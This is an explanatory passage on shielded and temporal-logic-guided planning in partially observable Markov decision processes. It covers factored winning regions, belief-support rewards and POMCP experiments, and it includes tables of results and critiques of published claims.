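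The particles can also miss a possible outcome of an action. If only three particles represent a state and the planner simulates each once, there is a 51% chance that none overshoots. Such errors always weaken the shield, because every subset of a winning support is also winning. Missing particles can therefore make a dangerous support look safe, but not the reverse.

The caveat also applies to on-the-fly backtracking, because the checks there use the same kind of particle sets, though Sheng and colleagues do not repeat it. Storing the exact support in each node, as G-POMCP does, would remove the problem.

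### One winning region per room

Computing a winning region becomes too slow for large models. Sheng and colleagues therefore split the model into parts, such as the four rooms of the 6×6 grid. Each room's submodel also includes the cells outside the room that the robot can reach in one move.

The algorithm starts with the room that contains the flag and computes its winning region. Any cells where the robot can safely enter this room become goals for the neighbouring rooms. The algorithm then computes the neighbours' winning regions and repeats the process until no room gains a new goal. Sheng and colleagues prove that the regions together form a winning region for the whole model.

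This factored region can be smaller than the one for the undivided model. In one of their examples, the robot enters a room at a cell from which every way forward risks a collision. It can step back into the previous room and try again until it overshoots into the next cell, which is safe. This works with probability one. But the entry cell is winning only if the previous room is, and vice versa. Since the algorithm looks at one room at a time, it never adds either to the region.

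The table shows the average return over ten runs, with 40,000 simulations per decision. "Root" stands for prior pruning and "all steps" for on-the-fly backtracking. The limit for computing a winning region was one hour.

| Problem | States | Unsafe visits, no shield | No shield | Central, root | Central, all steps | Factored, root | Factored, all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6×6 | 37 | 1.0 | 979 | 930 | 968 | 922 | 969 |
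| Obstacle, 8×8 | 65 | 2.0 | 972 | 977 | 980 | 963 | 980 |
| Obstacle, 9×9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 944 | 962 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuel, 6×6 | 272 | 20.4 | 861 | 796 | 940 | 913 | 918 |
| Refuel, 9×9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −262 | 905 | −260 | 761 |
| Refuel, 12×12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | timeout | timeout | −248 | 934 |
| Rocksample, 3 rocks | 4,157 | 0.7 | 1,001 | 493 | 1,021 | 841 | 1,062 |
| Rocksample, 4 rocks | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | timeout | timeout | 407 | 1,092 |
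| Rocksample, 6 rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | timeout | timeout | −119 | 540 |

No shielded robot entered an unsafe state in these tests. Ten runs without a violation are weak evidence on their own, since they show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of runs would violate the requirement. The argument for safety therefore depends on the winning region and on how well the particles cover the belief support.

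On the largest Rocksample problem, the central shield timed out after an hour. The factored shields were ready in time and prevented all violations, but the average return fell from 1,008 without a shield to 540 with on-the-fly backtracking and −119 with prior pruning. Reaching the target earns 1,000, so a negative average means that the robot seldom got there. The shield keeps a safe path to the target available, but the planner may still fail to find it.

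On-the-fly backtracking earned more reward than prior pruning in every comparison. In the largest Refuel problem, it earned a reward of 934, whereas the unshielded robot averaged a reward of −199 and 192 visits to unsafe states. These visits are probably so frequent because a robot with an empty battery is in an unsafe state at every later step.

Sheng and colleagues describe the search time added by shielding as negligible, though shielding roughly doubled the time per decision on the smallest Rocksample problem, from 0.16 seconds to between 0.32 and 0.36. On the smallest Refuel problem, prior pruning cut the time per decision from 0.84 to 0.14 seconds because the planner had fewer actions to explore.

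### Turning a formula into a reward

A reach-avoid shield cannot express a requirement such as visiting a place infinitely often. Bouton and colleagues instead translate the temporal-logic formula into a reward for an ordinary planner. They form the product of the POMDP and the formula's automaton, then look for success states, from which an agent that could see the state could satisfy the formula with probability one. The planner gets a reward of 1 for reaching a success state and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected reward is the probability of reaching a success state.

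Bouton and colleagues use the offline planner SARSOP, which computes lower and upper bounds on the expected reward, and therefore on this probability. In the Rock Sample task, which requires collecting a good rock, avoiding bad ones and reaching the exit, SARSOP took 87 seconds on a model with 12,545 states and found that the best probability was between 0.979 and 0.980. It had more trouble with a smaller problem of 2,402 states, in which a drone must cross an area without being detected by an agent that it can see only at close range. There it ran out of memory after three and a half hours, with bounds of 0.94 and about 0.96. Bouton and colleagues explain that the beliefs are harder to approximate in this problem because the agent could be in many places outside the drone's field of view. They suggest that an online planner could replace SARSOP, but the convergence guarantee would be lost.

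However, reaching a success state is not always enough. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to visit certain states infinitely often and must first choose between actions $a$ and $c$. After $c$, it can satisfy this requirement by repeating $a$. After $a$, it is in one of two states that look the same, and it has to play $c$ in one of them, but $c$ leads to a dead end in the other. An agent that saw the state could succeed from both, so both count as success states and the reward is the same for $a$ and $c$, even though only $c$ is right.

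Zhou and colleagues ran the method of Bouton and colleagues on a slightly larger example, and it returned a satisfaction probability of 1 for a policy that never satisfied the formula. The theorem that the expected reward equals the best probability of satisfaction is therefore wrong for some formulas. It holds when reaching a success state is enough to satisfy the formula, as in "no trap until the goal". The tasks that Bouton and colleagues tested appear unaffected, because they do not require the agent to keep choosing different actions in states that look the same.

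### A reward for certified success only

Almost-sure satisfaction depends only on the belief support, which is the fact that makes shields possible. Zhou and colleagues use the same fact to correct the reward. Before execution, their algorithm looks for winning supports in the product of the POMDP and the automaton. To reduce computation, it considers only supports that overlap with a part of the product where an agent could succeed if it saw the state.

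The algorithm searches these for groups of supports within which the agent can stay forever and reach every support from every other. If one support in such a group consists entirely of accepting states, the whole group is winning, because the agent can keep returning to that support. Otherwise, it pairs each support with each state in that support and checks whether the formula can hold with probability one from every pair.

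The reward of a belief $b$ is then

$$\hat R(b) = \max_{\Theta}\, b(\Theta),$$

where $\Theta$ ranges over the certified winning supports contained in the support of $b$, and $b(\Theta)$ is the probability that the true state is in $\Theta$. If the whole support is winning, the reward is 1. If it contains no winning support, the reward is 0.

Taking the maximum ensures that the reward never exceeds the true probability of satisfaction. Suppose the belief covers four states. Repeating $a$ succeeds from the first two, only $c$ succeeds from the third, and nothing is certain to succeed from the fourth. Adding the probabilities of the first three would give a probability of success that no single policy can achieve. The reward is instead the combined probability of the first two states or the probability of the third, whichever is higher.

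POMCP cannot use this reward directly, because each of its simulations follows a single particle and the reward depends on the whole belief. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet, in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, deal with belief-dependent rewards by simulating several states at a time. Zhou and colleagues keep single particles but store the exact belief support in every node of the search tree. They recover it from the history by starting from the set of possible initial states and applying the same update as a shield after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

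$$\Theta' = \Big(\bigcup_{s \in \Theta} \mathrm{Post}_s(a)\Big) \cap \{s' : o \text{ is possible in } s'\},$$

where $\mathrm{Post}_s(a)$ is the set of states that $a$ can lead to from $s$. For the robot on slippery ground, the support {2, 3} becomes {3, 4, 5} after a move east, unless the observation rules out some of these cells. Cell 5 would be in the set even if the robot overshot only once in a million moves.

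A particle receives a reward of 1 as soon as it reaches a node whose whole support is winning. If only part of the support is winning, the planner has an extra action for each winning subset $\Theta$, which stops the search and follows the certified policy for $\Theta$. The particle then receives 1 if it lies in $\Theta$ and 0 otherwise, so the average over many particles approaches $b(\Theta)$.

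Stopping is optional because continuing often gives a better result. In one example, the agent believes with probability 0.1 that it is in a winning state, so stopping there gives it a certified chance of 0.1. Taking one more action before stopping raises the probability to 0.73.

In the example where the older reward led to a policy that never succeeded, the new planner found a route to a belief with probability 0.8 on a winning state. In the run, 792 of the 1,000 particles were in that state. The certificate proves that the final policy works from that state, but the planner estimates the probability of being there from particles, so errors in the particles affect the estimate but not the list of winning supports.

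### Near-zero results on large models

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on product models with up to 43,200 states, for which computing the reward took 191 seconds and planning 183 seconds on a single processor thread. They used 30,000 simulations per decision. In the grid problems, a robot must avoid traps and either reach a goal once or keep returning to it:

| Grid | Product states, reach once | Probability, reach once | Product states, keep returning | Probability, keep returning |
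|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 300 | 0.689 | 200 | 0.726 |
| 50×50 | 7,500 | 0.334 | 5,000 | 0.530 |
| 100×100 | 30,000 | 0.272 | 20,000 | 0.308 |
| 120×120 | 43,200 | 0.000 | 28,800 | 0.058 |

The results cannot be the best possible probabilities. A robot that keeps returning to the goal also reaches it once, so the first task (reaching the goal once) is never harder than the second (returning to it repeatedly), yet the planner did worse on the first task in all four grids. Zhou and colleagues reverse the implication between the two formulas, but draw the right conclusion about the probabilities. They attribute the difference to the first task's larger automaton, which makes the search deeper and requires more computation.

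On the 120×120 grid, reaching the goal once must be possible with a probability of at least about 0.058, because the planner achieved that on the harder task. The 0.000 is therefore the result of a failed search. The same probably happened in Rock Sample, where the robot has to find a good rock and stay there. The probability was 0.469 on a 4×4 map and 0.455 on a 5×5 map, but only 0.003 on a 7×7 map, although map size should make little difference when the robot has unlimited time. The reward is zero until a simulation reaches a belief with a winning part, so until then the planner has no information about which direction to take.

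These failures are safe in the sense that the planner does not guarantee a success it cannot achieve. They also show that the time needed to compute the reward is a poor predictor of whether POMCP can use it. On the 7×7 Rock Sample map, computing the reward took only 0.21 seconds.

### Tree search when the formula is about beliefs

For the drone that must locate a target before landing, Xuan and Wang's planner does no safety computation in advance except building the formula's automaton. Each node of the search tree stores an exact belief, and the planner gives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts.

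The automaton does not make the tree branch more, because the action and observation determine the next belief and therefore the next automaton state. The drone has five actions and five possible observations, so the tree has 25 branches per step with or without the automaton.

Xuan and Wang prove that the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to zero as the number of simulations grows, if the search horizon is long enough. They first show that a long enough finite horizon approximates an infinite one, since extending the horizon can only add successful runs.

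The theorem does not give a useful bound for their experiment. With $K$ branches per step, depth $D$ and $n$ simulations, the error is of the order of

$$\frac{K D \log n + K^D}{n}.$$

For 25 branches and a depth of 20, $K^D$ is about $9 \times 10^{27}$, but the planner ran only 2,000 simulations per decision. Successful runs also took about 41 steps on average, twice the search depth, so the early searches usually could not reach the end of the task. The 87% success rate is therefore an experimental result, and the drone had no certified lower bound in any particular run.
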